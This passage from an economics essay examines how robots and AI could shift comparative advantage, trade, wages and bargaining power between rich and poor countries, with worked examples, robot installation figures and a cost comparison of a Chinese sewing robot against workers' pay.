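Tariffs could also help workers who lose out to imports, but they raise prices for everyone in order to help a few, which Costinot and Werning compare to "acupuncture with a fork". It is better to help those workers directly if the government can. If it can redistribute only through an income tax, some tariff may be worthwhile. Costinot and Werning calculated a tariff of 0.07% for American imports from China, using estimates of how Chinese competition had affected wages at different levels of pay. The tariff is small because large changes in imports had changed relative wages only modestly.

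The oldest exception is that a large country can use a tariff to push down the price it pays foreigners. In one model that Costinot and Werning cite, the best tariff for this purpose is around 60% for the median country if nobody retaliates. But studies of the recent US trade war found that American buyers paid almost the whole tariff on Chinese goods. These studies don't settle the matter, because they didn't measure export prices, which a tariff might also raise. Choke prices provide a more unusual exception. In *Bad Trade*, an earlier version of their paper, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2022) work out the lowest tariffs that would guarantee that countries gain from trade.

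### Wages and the volume of trade

Comparative advantage determines who should make what, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. Suppose a robot can make 20 shirts or 20 jackets in an hour, and a worker can make two shirts or one jacket. The robot gives up a jacket for every shirt and the worker only half a jacket, so she has a comparative advantage in shirts. If firms can rent as many robots as they like for $5 an hour, she can earn at most 25 cents a shirt, or 50 cents an hour. That is twice what she could earn from jackets, but less than the 80 cents the garment worker in the earlier example could make on a farm. If the robots cost $1 an hour, she could earn at most 10 cents an hour.

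A 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib defends comparative advantage but concedes that wages could converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's skills, as in a model by Restrepo (2025). The essay argues, however, that computing power will stay scarce because chips are approaching physical limits and people find new uses for computing as it gets cheaper.

Scarcity alone wouldn't guarantee a living wage. In the shirt example, the worker's hourly wage always buys two shirts, however cheap robots become, because shirts get cheaper too. But she also needs food and housing, which take land and energy that others may want for robots and data centres. If food and rent don't get cheaper along with shirts, she could have a comparative advantage and still be unable to live on her pay. The optimistic case on wages therefore depends on people remaining much better than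 machines at some valuable work, or on machines remaining expensive.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee much trade. If B in the energy example needed 4.4 units of energy for a tonne of metal, it would give up 1.1 batches of clothes to make each tonne, compared with one batch in A. A would still have a comparative advantage in metal, but the two countries would stop trading if combined freight and tariffs on the metal and the clothes exceeded about 10%.

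## The view that the advantage moves to countries rich in machines and energy

A third view is that, if trade continues after cheap labour stops being an advantage, countries will export whatever their robots, computing power, energy, minerals and large industries let them make cheaply. Countries whose only advantage is cheap workers would struggle to export manufactured goods.

Automation makes these other inputs more important even if their prices stay the same. The garment in the earlier example took an hour of work, which cost $23 more in the North than in the South. If machines do 95% of that work, the difference in labour cost falls to $1.15. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in one country and 5 cents in another, the lower price saves 20 cents on a garment that takes 2 kilowatt-hours, so wages still matter more. On a tonne of metal that takes 10,000 kilowatt-hours, it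 saves $1,000. If the metal also takes 10 hours of work, paying no wages at all would save only $250 compared with paying Northern wages. The view is most plausible for goods that need a lot of energy or machinery.

### China's move from cheap workers to robots

China first became a large exporter when its labour was very cheap, but in JETRO's survey its factory workers now cost seven times as much as Bangladeshi ones. China is now by far the largest buyer of industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts the robots that factories install each year. The figures for 2025, rounded, come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*:

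| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | 5,200 | −7% |
| Brazil | 4,300 | +38% |

China accounted for 59% of the world total, and Chinese firms supplied 55% of the robots installed there. According to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), Chinese factories used 2,027,000 robots in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier.

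But China has fewer robots per worker than other industrial powers. It has 166 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*). At that density, its 2 million robots imply about 120 million factory workers, so China's exports still depend heavily on people.

The robots are also concentrated in a few industries. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72% of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If robots are helping China to outcompete poorer countries, the effect should appear in those industries well before it appears in clothing.

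Greeven (2026), in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots*, expects robots themselves to become a major export. The first "China shock" to other countries' industries came from cheap manufactured goods, and the second from advanced ones such as electric cars and batteries. Greeven, who teaches management at the business school IMD, thinks the third will come from AI-powered robots for factories, homes and services. He argues that China leads in manufacturing and has the largest training ground for robots and the leading open-source AI models. But he concedes that deploying robots is easier than getting lasting productivity gains from them.

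If he is right, poor countries could gain or lose. Cheap Chinese robots would help a factory in Germany replace Bangladeshi workers, but a factory in Bangladesh could buy them too.

### How robots could increase trade and still shut out poorer exporters

As a country's wages rise, it usually gives up some labour-intensive exports, and poorer countries take them over. *Manufacturing led export strategies still make sense* (*Addis Fortune*) argues that poor countries can still grow by exporting manufactured goods, provided that middle-income countries leave the markets they now dominate.

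China's shrinking workforce should push it to give up these markets, but it may not need to if robots make up for the missing workers, as China intends. Greeven cites a projection that the country's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to 300 million by the end of the century.

The garment example shows how this could happen. Add a large middle-income exporter where workers cost $6 an hour. Its busy ports and frequent sailings keep freight and tariffs down to $3 a garment, compared with $4 for the South. Suppose all three places can use robots at $1 an hour:

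| | Cost to Northern buyers, no automation | Cost with 80% of the work automated |
|---|---|---|
| North | $25.00 | $5.80 |
| Large exporter | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| South | $6.00 | $5.20 |

Before automation, the large exporter's higher wages add $4 to the cost of each garment compared with the South. After automation they add only 80 cents, which is less than the dollar the exporter saves on freight and tariffs. Northern buyers switch to the large exporter, and they probably buy more clothes because the price has fallen from $6 to $5. Trade grows, but the South loses its orders unless its workers accept $1 an hour instead of $2.

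However, the large exporter has the advantage only between 75% and about 84% automation. Below that range, the South is cheaper. Above it, the North does better to make its own garments, as the pessimists expect. If freight and tariffs were $2 lower for both exporters, the North would need to automate about 95% before making its own garments was the better choice. A robot-rich exporter is therefore likely to keep its advantage longest in goods that are cheap to ship for their value, such as electronics.

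Comparative advantage also limits what one country can dominate. If carmakers in a machine-rich country will pay more for its robots and engineers than clothing makers will, garments become more expensive to make there. Poor countries might then keep their clothing industries but find it harder to follow South Korea and Taiwan into electronics.

This limit works because a country that sells more abroad eventually spends the proceeds there, which gives other countries something to sell. A country can delay that spending for years by running a trade surplus and lending or investing the money abroad. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, warns that China's dominance in manufacturing and the rise of AI could together create new economic imbalances "on a massive scale".

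### Who gains from AI when countries trade

*AI Meets Trade* (2026), by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimates how much AI will raise incomes in different countries over ten years. The paper covers AI tools that speed up tasks such as coding and customer service, rather than factory robots, but it addresses the same question about countries that adopt a technology late.

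They first estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each industry and country:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

This estimate uses a gain of 30% per task, based on experiments with workers. If AI could help with 40% of an industry's tasks, and the share of firms using it rose by 30 percentage points, productivity would rise by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6%, over the decade.

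The rise in AI use is the hardest part to predict, so the estimates cover three speeds of adoption. In the central scenario, AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did. If it spread as fast as mobile phones, the gains would be about 50% larger on average, and if it spread as slowly as electricity, they would be about 40% smaller.

They then put these productivity gains into a model of 76 economies that trade with one another. Higher productivity lowers an industry's prices, and firms and households everywhere change what they buy in response. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, depending on the country, which raises that income by between 1% and 10% over ten years. The United States is near the top, along with countries such as Switzerland and Britain that specialise in finance and other knowledge-intensive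 services. Israel, South Korea, Ireland and Sweden also do well because conditions there favour adoption.

Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, which account for up to half of the total gain in the Latin American and Central and Eastern European members of the OECD. But AI also lowers the price of what those countries sell. Suppose a country exports $20 of goods and services and imports the same amount. If AI abroad makes its imports 5% cheaper, it saves $1. If foreign competition also forces it to cut its export prices by 5%, it loses $1 and is no better off.

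Filippucci and colleagues calculated how much each country would gain from other countries' AI if it were the only one not to adopt it. Imports became cheaper, but export revenue fell, so real incomes did not necessarily improve much. The loss of competitiveness was greatest in countries that export knowledge-intensive services, the services whose prices AI lowers most.

Firms may also learn to use AI from foreign suppliers that already use it. Under strong assumptions about such learning, productivity gains triple in some Latin American members of the OECD, but most countries gain little extra.

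These projections don't account for firms that bring work home because of AI, or for power shortages that slow its spread. The model also assumes that competition among AI suppliers passes the gains on to users. Filippucci and colleagues publish results only for the OECD and the G20, which leaves out Bangladesh and nearly all of Africa.

### Two assessments for developing countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI could let those countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to B&FT's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in amid weak growth* (2026). If this refers to income, it is extremely ambitious. Even at a slow 1% a year, income per head grows 2.7-fold in a century, and matching that in a decade would require growth of more than 10% a year.

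The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has warned that AI could widen the gap between countries, but it also sees room for catching up. UNDP's *The macroeconomic consequences of AI* (2025) describes hopes in emerging and developing economies that rising productivity could add two to four percentage points a year to growth. Even two points would be twice the largest gain in Filippucci and colleagues' central scenario.

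The two institutions disagree less than it seems, because the World Bank's view depends on governments quickly closing gaps in electricity, internet connections, skills and the quality of institutions. Many poor countries have tried to close these gaps for decades, and if they don't succeed now, they will probably fall further behind. In an IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) similarly conclude that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the capacity to use it.

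### Processing raw materials near their source

A country with ore or cheap power can sell something that robots elsewhere can't replace. FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) forecasts that developing countries will earn foreign currency partly from manufactured goods based on their own commodities. Processing ore in the country that mines it saves freight. If an ore is 2% metal, a smelter abroad must ship in 50 tonnes for every tonne of metal it makes.

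Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel in 2020 to force companies to smelt it there. Its exports of processed nickel have since grown several times over, according to Under Development's *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, although Chinese companies own the smelters and the environmental damage is heavy. In Namibia, the Oshivela plant began making iron with clean power in 2025.

The obstacle is that such plants need a lot of capital and few workers. Oshivela employs dozens of people, whereas a garment factory might employ thousands. Under Development estimates that a plant to freeze-dry Madagascar's surplus lychees would employ hundreds at best, in a country of 30 million.

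Exporting the energy itself is even harder. A proposed 4,000-kilometre cable from Morocco would have supplied 8% of Britain's electricity at about half the price of power from Britain's new nuclear plant. But the British government refused to back it because the power wasn't "home-grown".

Data centres can turn cheap power into computing, which costs little to send abroad. Rich countries may leave some of this business to others. Huang notes that measures to limit data centres won more than 70% of the vote in 30 local contests in the American midterm elections of 2026. But Under Development predicts that displaced projects will go "to the Gulf" rather than to Ghana, because poor countries tend to need their spare electricity as they grow. Ethiopia, for instance, began selling surplus hydropower to bitcoin miners in 2022 but was winding down the contracts within three years because its own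 demand had risen. Even a very large data centre employs only 100 to 200 people, and most of the profit goes to its operator.

### Serving the home market

Rodrik puts more hope in services for local customers, such as shops and transport, which face little foreign competition. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) agrees that AI threatens these services less than it threatens call centres. But he doubts they can grow much without manufacturing, because lorries need goods to carry and shops need goods to sell. Shops could sell imports, but only if the country earned the foreign currency to pay for them.

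### Acquiring robots

Proenca argues that poor countries should own the machines, which he thinks would do more for them than buying shares in AI companies, leaving matters to the market, or relying on money sent home by workers abroad. Under Development, by contrast, considers migration the most promising option. It cites the roughly $654 billion that migrants sent to poorer countries in 2024, but concedes that the Philippines has exported labour since 1974 without an industrial take-off.

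Proenca's case rests on the idea that returns on investment diminish more slowly as machines take over more tasks. Today, a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon runs short of workers. In a standard economic formula, if machines account for a share *s* of production costs, doubling them multiplies output by 2ˢ. Output rises by 26% if *s* is a third and by 87% if it is nine-tenths. If machines do everything, output doubles, and a country can keep growing by reinvesting what its machines produce.

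He thinks software alone would do much less for the poorest countries. Most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo work in farming, and the country lacks roads, lorries and houses, so better AI lawyers and consultants would leave most of its poverty in place. Tadepalli calls the proposal the most optimistic growth strategy and gives self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples of useful machines. Governments can also import machines much faster than they can educate a workforce.

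Proenca would choose each country's policies after diagnosing what stops its firms from investing. According to Tadepalli, the biggest obstacle is paying for the machines. A farm that borrows $10,000 abroad at 10% to buy a drone owes $1,000 a year in interest, payable in dollars, but sells its maize for local currency. The country earns or saves dollars if the drone increases the harvest and the extra maize is exported or replaces imported food, but not if the drone only replaces farm workers.

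Governments could instead raise the money at home, as East Asian governments did by paying savers very low interest and lending their money cheaply to industry. That is harder where people have little to save. Proenca expects AI investment in rich countries to push up interest rates. Tadepalli fears that, if this happens, heavily indebted governments could default before they buy many robots.

Foreign companies can avoid the problem by bringing their own machines. The IFR reports that robot installations in Brazil's car industry more than tripled in 2025, probably because of investment by Chinese carmakers. But the profits then belong to the foreign owners, which Proenca wants to avoid.

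Local ownership wouldn't guarantee that most people gained either. When textile factories drove growth, much of the new income went to workers as wages. Income from robots goes to whoever owns them, so other people would benefit mainly if prices fell or the government taxed and redistributed that income. Tadepalli is confident that the United States would redistribute enough, but much less confident about poor countries, where governments that no longer need workers may also see less reason to educate them.

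## How bargaining power could pass to asset owners

Bargaining power depends on what each side would get without a deal (its outside option), so income from robots doesn't by itself give their owners power over anyone. A side gets more of the surplus, the joint gain from agreeing, when its own outside option is good and the other side's is poor. Automation could improve the outside options of firms, investors and landowners while worsening those of workers and poor countries.

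### Workers and firms

Suppose an hour of a worker's time earns a firm $30, and she could otherwise make $2 an hour on a farm. If the firm has no other way to get the work done, the two have a surplus of $28 to divide. An equal split gives her $14 on top of her $2, so her wage is $16 and the firm keeps $14.

If a robot that does the same work for $10 an hour comes onto the market, the firm could make $20 without the worker. The surplus then shrinks to $8, which is the $30 less her $2 and the firm's $20. Her half is $4, so her wage falls to $6. The firm doesn't install the robot, because her wage is now below the robot's $10.

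Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, argues that it suits alternatives a party can use while talks continue. A firm has such an alternative if it rents robots by the hour during a dispute. If the firm must instead buy a robot and abolish the job, using the alternative ends the talks, and a different rule applies.

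Under that rule, the firm can threaten to replace her only if it would gain by doing so. At a wage of $16, it would gain because the robot would raise its profit from $14 to $20. Once she offers to work for $10, the firm has nothing to gain from the robot, so the threat of replacement caps her wage at $10 but can't push it lower. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls this the outside option principle.

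| Robot's cost per hour | Wage if the firm can use the robot during talks | Wage if using the robot ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | $16 | $16 |
| $18 | $10 | $16 |
| $10 | $6 | $10 |
| $4 | $3 | $4 |

The two rules differ most on the $18 robot, which costs more than the worker did. It lowers her wage by $6 under the first rule but has no effect under the second. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested both rules on students in London, and the second predicted their bargains much better. This gives some reason to doubt that robots hold down wages before they are cheap enough to use.

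Both columns assume the two sides are equally patient. Muthoo points out that poor people are usually in more of a hurry to reach a deal, and so get less than half the surplus. A firm whose robots keep working through a strike can also wait longer.

A worker can lose bargaining power in this way only if she earns a rent. At $16 an hour her rent is $14, whereas the garment worker's in the earlier example was only $1.20. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that firms target jobs that pay rents for automation, because a machine saves them the most in those jobs.

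This can be wasteful, as Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue. If a union holds the wage at $16, the firm saves $6 an hour by installing the $10 robot, but the worker loses $14 by going back to the farm. Together they are $8 worse off, because the firm has spent $10 to free a worker who then produces only $2.

A farm worker whose job a robot could do is best protected by having another employer who needs her for something robots can't do. If a hospital offers her $12 an hour, she can earn that whatever the farm pays or the robot costs. The threat of automation may even create jobs. In the model of the American economy in *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), a firm that can't fill a job may automate it later. This option lets the firm hold out for a lower wage, but it also makes an open position more valuable, so firms create more openings.

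Lower pay also slows automation, because the firm would save $6 an hour by replacing a worker paid $16 but nothing by replacing one paid $10. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the limit of this correction. If wages fall almost to the cost of AI, people keep their jobs but can't buy much, so firms lose customers much as they would after layoffs.

### Multinationals and host countries

A poor country bargains with a foreign company in a similar way. Suppose the company would save $20 million a year by putting a factory there instead of at home. The government can ask for up to $20 million a year in taxes, training or purchases from local suppliers. If it asks for more, the company would do better to build at home. If automation cuts the saving to $5 million, the limit also falls to $5 million.

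What the government actually gets depends on how much the country wants the factory. Suppose the factory pays local workers $8 million a year more than they could earn elsewhere:

| | Company's saving | Workers' gain | Each side's half of the total | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $20m | $8m | $14m | $6m |
| Saving falls | $5m | $8m | $6.5m | −$1.5m |
| Saving and jobs both fall | $5m | $2m | $3.5m | $1.5m |

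The country's half includes what its workers gain, and tax makes up the rest. In the second row the tax is negative, meaning the government pays the company to come. In the third row the automated factory employs fewer people, so the government has less reason to subsidise it and can collect a little tax again, but the country's total gain is only a quarter of what it was.

These figures are for a company whose only alternative is to stay at home. If a neighbouring country offered a saving of $18 million and asked for nothing in return, the first country could ask for at most $2 million. Countries that compete like this had little bargaining power even when their labour was valuable, so they have little to lose to automation.

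Muthoo expects poor countries to get worse terms than rich ones in trade negotiations too, because they are more eager for a quick agreement. A government can strengthen its position by making public promises that would be hard to break, but it then risks getting no deal.

Governments could also agree not to undercut one another. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, discuss a global minimum tax on multinationals for this purpose. If only one host country taxed the factory $4 million a year, that country would lose most of its $5 million advantage. If every country charged at least that much, the company couldn't avoid the tax by moving.

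Companies can also shift profits on paper by choosing the prices at which their subsidiaries trade with one another. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using a formula to divide a company's worldwide profits between countries. If the formula counted only sales, a poor country that made millions of shirts but bought few of them would have almost no profit to tax.

A host country that offers more than cheap labour keeps more of its bargaining power. Companies also went abroad to be near growing markets, and robots don't change where the customers are. Once a company has filled a factory with expensive machinery, it may be reluctant to leave, which lets the host country ask for more. A company that foresees this will want guarantees before it builds. A country that owns something the company can't get elsewhere may gain power as machines get cheaper.

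### Owners of whatever stays scarce

If anyone can build robots, competition leaves robot owners with only a normal return on their investment. Most of the gain then goes to the owners of the things robots need that nobody can make more of.

Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour, excluding energy, and uses one unit of energy an hour to make goods worth $8. If energy is scarce, robot owners bid its price up to $3. A person who does the same job with the same energy can earn at most $5. Now better methods raise the value of the goods to $11, whether a person or a robot makes them. Investors build more robots and bid the price of energy up to $6. Robots and people still earn $5 an hour, while the owners of energy get the whole $3 increase.

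Korinek and Stiglitz reach this result for the case where machines can fully replace workers but still need natural resources. If machines can fully replace natural resources instead, all the long-run gains go to labour. Workers also gain in the long run if production needs only people and machines, because investors keep adding machines until the return on them falls back to normal, and labour is the only input they can't increase. Who gains therefore depends on which input remains both scarce and necessary.

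Even in that last case workers can lose at first, before investors have had time to add machines. In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model, output per worker is *k*^α, where *k* is capital per worker and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Workers get the rest:

wage = (1 − α) × k^α

Automation raises α. This gives workers a smaller share of output, but it also raises output if *k* is above 1 in the model's units. If α rises from a third to a half, the results are:

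| Capital per worker (*k*) | Change in output | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +12% | −16% |
| 4 | +26% | −6% |
| 8 | +41% | +6% |

Firms automate in all three cases because doing so raises output, but wages rise only where capital is plentiful. For a small rise in α, wages rise if capital per worker exceeds e^(1/(1 − α)), which is about 4.5 when α starts at a third.

A country that exports only its people's work depends on the wage that work earns, so if that wage falls, the whole country can become poorer while the world gets richer. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no institution can do this between countries.

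Natural resources don't necessarily protect a country either. Korinek and Stiglitz show that resource-saving technology can make resource exporters poorer in the same way, and they expected AI to reduce overall demand for energy and resources. Five years later, Rethink Priorities expected AI to increase demand for electricity and for minerals such as cobalt and rare earths. Oil exporters could therefore fare very differently from cobalt exporters.

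Some assets are scarce only because of patents or a lack of competitors. AI is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, and a company with many users collects data that helps it stay ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore expect a few firms in a few countries to dominate.

If a robot costs $1 an hour to provide and replaces a worker who costs $2, a company with a patent on it can charge just under $2 and keep nearly the whole saving. If ten companies make similar robots, the price falls towards $1, and the saving passes to clothing factories and then, if they compete too, to people who buy clothes. Owners' power is therefore weakest where rivals can copy what they own. Patents expire and companies can build more chip factories, so high returns on computing power may not last, while land is a more durable source of rent.

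Governments can also tax rents without discouraging production. In the energy example, a tax of $3 a unit would take the whole windfall and leave the owners with the $3 they had before, so they would have no reason to sell less. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that companies that receive government aid, or build on publicly funded research, should put shares into a fund owned by all citizens. These policies work best when the owners and the displaced workers live in the same country, because Bangladesh, for example, can't tax a landowner in Texas.

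Workers can also be better off with a smaller share of income. If output rises from $100 to $130 while their share falls from 60% to 50%, their pay rises from $60 to $65. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages in this way, though some sectors could lose. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that AI would lower wages only if it replaced workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. But estimates based on earlier technology may be a poor guide to machines that can do nearly everything people do.

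### Investment that moves to rich countries

Investors have an outside option because they can put their money elsewhere. If they can earn 4% abroad, a government can tax a project that returns 8% by up to 4 percentage points before they leave. If automation raises the return abroad to 6%, the government can take only 2 points. Workers can't move as easily, so they bear more of the loss when investment leaves.

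*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full model behind the result that new technology draws investment towards advanced countries. In the model, two regions make the same good with workers, robots and ordinary capital such as buildings. The regions differ only in that the advanced one gets more output from the same inputs. Its income per head starts at 15 times that of the developing region, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Workers can't migrate, but savers can lend to either region.

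Because wages are higher in the advanced region, firms there use more robots per worker:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace people with robots when wages rise. If wages are 10 times as high in the advanced region, it has 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3, so better robots matter much more there.

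Alonso and colleagues model a doubling of robot productivity in both regions. When σ is 1, both regions gain equally. When σ is 3, output per head eventually rises by about 39% in the advanced region and by much less in the developing region. Output in the developing region falls at first because its savers lend to the advanced region, where returns are higher, which leaves its own workers with less capital. Wages also fall at first in both regions, further and for longer in the developing one, but rise in both in the long run.

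Savers in the developing region earn interest on what they lend to the advanced region. If their government stopped them from lending abroad, it would prevent most of the region's fall in output, but also almost all of the long-run rise in consumption. In the model, each region has a single household that owns everything, so the household that loses wages also receives the interest. In a real poor country, many people who lost wages would have no savings to lend.

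Another version of the model has two goods and two kinds of worker, and robots replace only unskilled workers. In the developing region, 98% of workers are unskilled, compared with 70% in the advanced one. As robots improve, the price of the developing region's exports falls, and the region's income can fall permanently.

How seriously to take these results depends largely on σ, which Alonso and colleagues did not estimate rigorously. They suggest that it lies between 1.5 and 3, based on a comparison of wages and robot numbers in 43 countries, and the temporary fall in output comes from the top of that range. They also assume perfect competition and wages that adjust until everyone has work. They leave out what factories learn by exporting, which could make the loss of investment more harmful, and the possibility that new technology helps poor countries skip stages of development.

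In the model, the developing region can buy robots and does buy more of them, but low wages limit their use. Anything that made the region's whole economy more productive, such as better institutions, would also make robots more worthwhile.

Who owns the robots also matters, which is why Proenca wants poor countries to own theirs. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region where firms replace workers with AI. If outsiders own the firms, the saved wages leave the region as dividends, and local businesses lose the displaced workers' spending. Resident owners spend the savings locally. But firms also pay to use the AI models, and that money leaves the region whoever owns the firms. So a locally owned factory that rents its software from a foreign company could still send much of its income abroad.

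### Governments that live on rents

A government that taxes wages at 20% collects another $20 whenever its citizens earn another $100, so it recovers part of what it spends on schools and roads that raise their wages. If it relied on mining royalties instead, its revenue wouldn't depend on whether its citizens prospered. Economists have long blamed this for part of the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments and slower growth.

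In his essay for The Argument, Yglesias expects AI to make the resource curse worse. If robots can do the digging, a mining company needs no local workers, only the legal right to extract. The internationally recognised government sells that right and does not have to share the money. A mine is also easier to seize than workers' skills. Anyone who takes power in a coup gets the same income, and everyone else gets nothing, so he fears endless rounds of violence.

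Rethink Priorities notes that bad governments have often improved because elites needed a productive workforce, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that during the Industrial Revolution, employers had reason to support mass education and large factories were fairly easy to unionise, so workers eventually gained political power as well as higher pay. Robots could reduce the need for educated workers and make strikes less of a threat.

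Rents can keep bad governments in power even without robots. Rethink Priorities points to Myanmar, where unregulated mining of rare earths boomed after the 2021 coup and helped finance the regime. Automation would make this problem worst where a government gets most of its revenue from rents and can hold power without public support. AI may make it easier to rule without that support by making surveillance cheaper.

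Some governments share their rents. Yglesias concedes that a few countries, notably in the Persian Gulf, have turned oil into high living standards for much of the population. Alaska puts oil revenue into a fund that pays its residents, but Alaskans could already vote when the oil money arrived.

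## How close robots are to undercutting low-wage workers

Automation weakens the bargaining power of workers and host countries only when employers could realistically use machines instead. To compete with garment workers in Bangladesh, a sewing robot would have to cost less than about a dollar an hour, and those on sale in late 2026 cost several times that. The gap is much smaller where wages are higher or the materials are easier to handle.

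### What a robot costs per hour

To compare a robot with a worker, spread its costs over the hours it runs:

cost per hour = (purchase price + installation) ÷ hours in its working life + hourly maintenance, energy and supervision

Dividing a robot's hourly cost by its speed relative to a person's gives the cost of an hour's worth of human work. A robot that costs $3 an hour and works half as fast as a person therefore costs $6 for the same work.

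The Aini, which the Chinese company Aitu launched in October 2026, is a useful test because it does the kind of sewing that poor countries export. It sells for 308,000 yuan, or about $45,000, according to 易 (2026), in *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人*. In China, the sum might look like this:

| Cost | Basis | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $45,000 over 5 years, at 6,000 hours a year | $1.50 |
| Installation | A fifth of the price | $0.30 |
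| Maintenance | A tenth of the price each year | $0.75 |
| Energy | 1 kilowatt at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.10 |
| Supervision | One technician per ten robots, on twice a worker's pay | $0.72 |
| Total | | $3.37 |

One shirt factory runs its Ainis 20 hours a day, or 6,000 hours over 300 days. Apart from these hours and the price, the entries are assumptions. Interest at 8% would add about 36 cents an hour.

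Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, puts the robot's efficiency at 50–70% of a worker's, according to 叶 (2026), in *时装厂来了机器人裁缝*. At 60%, the costs compare with factory pay as follows:

| | Worker, per hour | Robot, per hour | Robot, per hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $0.66 | $2.78 | $4.63 |
| Vietnam | $2.09 | $3.07 | $5.12 |
| China | $3.59 | $3.37 | $5.62 |
| United States | $29.77 | $8.60 | $14.33 |

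The robot's cost varies only because technicians earn more in some countries than in others. The pay figures come from different kinds of source:

- **Bangladesh:** the garment industry's new minimum wage of 17,000 taka ($138) a month, from The Express Tribune's *Bangladesh raises minimum wage by 36%* (2026).
- **Vietnam:** average pay at foreign-invested firms in all industries, from VietNamNet's *Average wages rise 12%, Lunar New Year bonuses up 4%* (2026).
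- **China:** average pay of migrant workers in manufacturing, from 易.
- **United States:** average pay of production workers in manufacturing in February 2026, from BLS's *Table B-8. Average hourly and weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees*.

The monthly figures are based on a 48-hour week, the Chinese average according to Trading Economics. Employers also pay for bonuses and social security, but these don't change the result in Bangladesh. JETRO's fuller figure for 2025 is 70 cents an hour, and a 36% rise would bring it to 95 cents. Even the 32,000 taka a month that Bangladeshi workers first demanded in 2026 comes to only $1.24 an hour.

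In Bangladesh, the robot costs seven times as much as a worker on the minimum wage. Even if it worked as fast as a person, its price would have to fall from $45,000 to about $7,500 to match the worker's cost. In Vietnam, it would have to fall to about $28,000.

In China, a robot as fast as a person would already be slightly cheaper than a migrant worker. The chairman of Aitu's parent company, the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology, expects robots to reach that speed on some mainstream production lines in the first half of 2027. At 60% of a person's speed, a robot would cost more than a migrant worker for the same output, but the same as a worker on the average Chinese manufacturing wage. Trading Economics gives the official average as 113,594 yuan a year, or about $6.63 an hour. This is higher than migrant pay, probably because it includes better-paid staff.

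The cost also depends heavily on how many hours a day the robot runs. If it ran for one eight-hour shift a day, an hour's worth of work in China would cost about $12 instead of $5.62. If it ran 20 hours a day and lasted ten years instead of five, the cost would be about $4.10. Small factories with irregular orders would therefore find it hard to use robots profitably.

Aitu is more optimistic and estimates that an Aini pays for itself in two years where labour costs are average and in 18 months where they are high. 易 calculates that a two-year payback requires net savings of about 12,800 yuan a month, 2.5 times a migrant worker's pay. *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026) reports Zhang's claim that a robot running 24 hours a day does the work of two or three people. But at 50–70% of a worker's speed, it would do the work of only 1.5 to 2.1 people on eight-hour shifts.

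In the United States the robot costs about half as much as a worker, but that isn't enough to bring the clothing industry back, because an American factory has to compete with imported clothes rather than with American workers. In the earlier garment example, the North could compete only if robots cost no more than $6 for an hour's worth of work. An Aini in the United States would cost $14.33, or $8.60 if it were as fast as a person.

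### Why cloth is hard to handle

Industrial sewing machines have long stitched quickly and accurately, but people still do most of the handling, such as picking up, smoothing, turning over and lining up pieces of cloth. This work is hard to automate because cloth slips, stretches and creases when a robot lifts it, whereas a car door keeps its shape. In People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compares handling fabric to "picking up tofu". In 2016 the American company Sewbo got round the problem by stiffening the fabric of a T-shirt, letting a robot sew it and then softening it again.

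Changing fashions make this harder because a factory may switch from shirts to trousers, or from cotton to mesh, and a robot that has learned one may fail at the other. If technicians have to retrain and adjust the robots for every new style, the stoppages can cancel out the savings.

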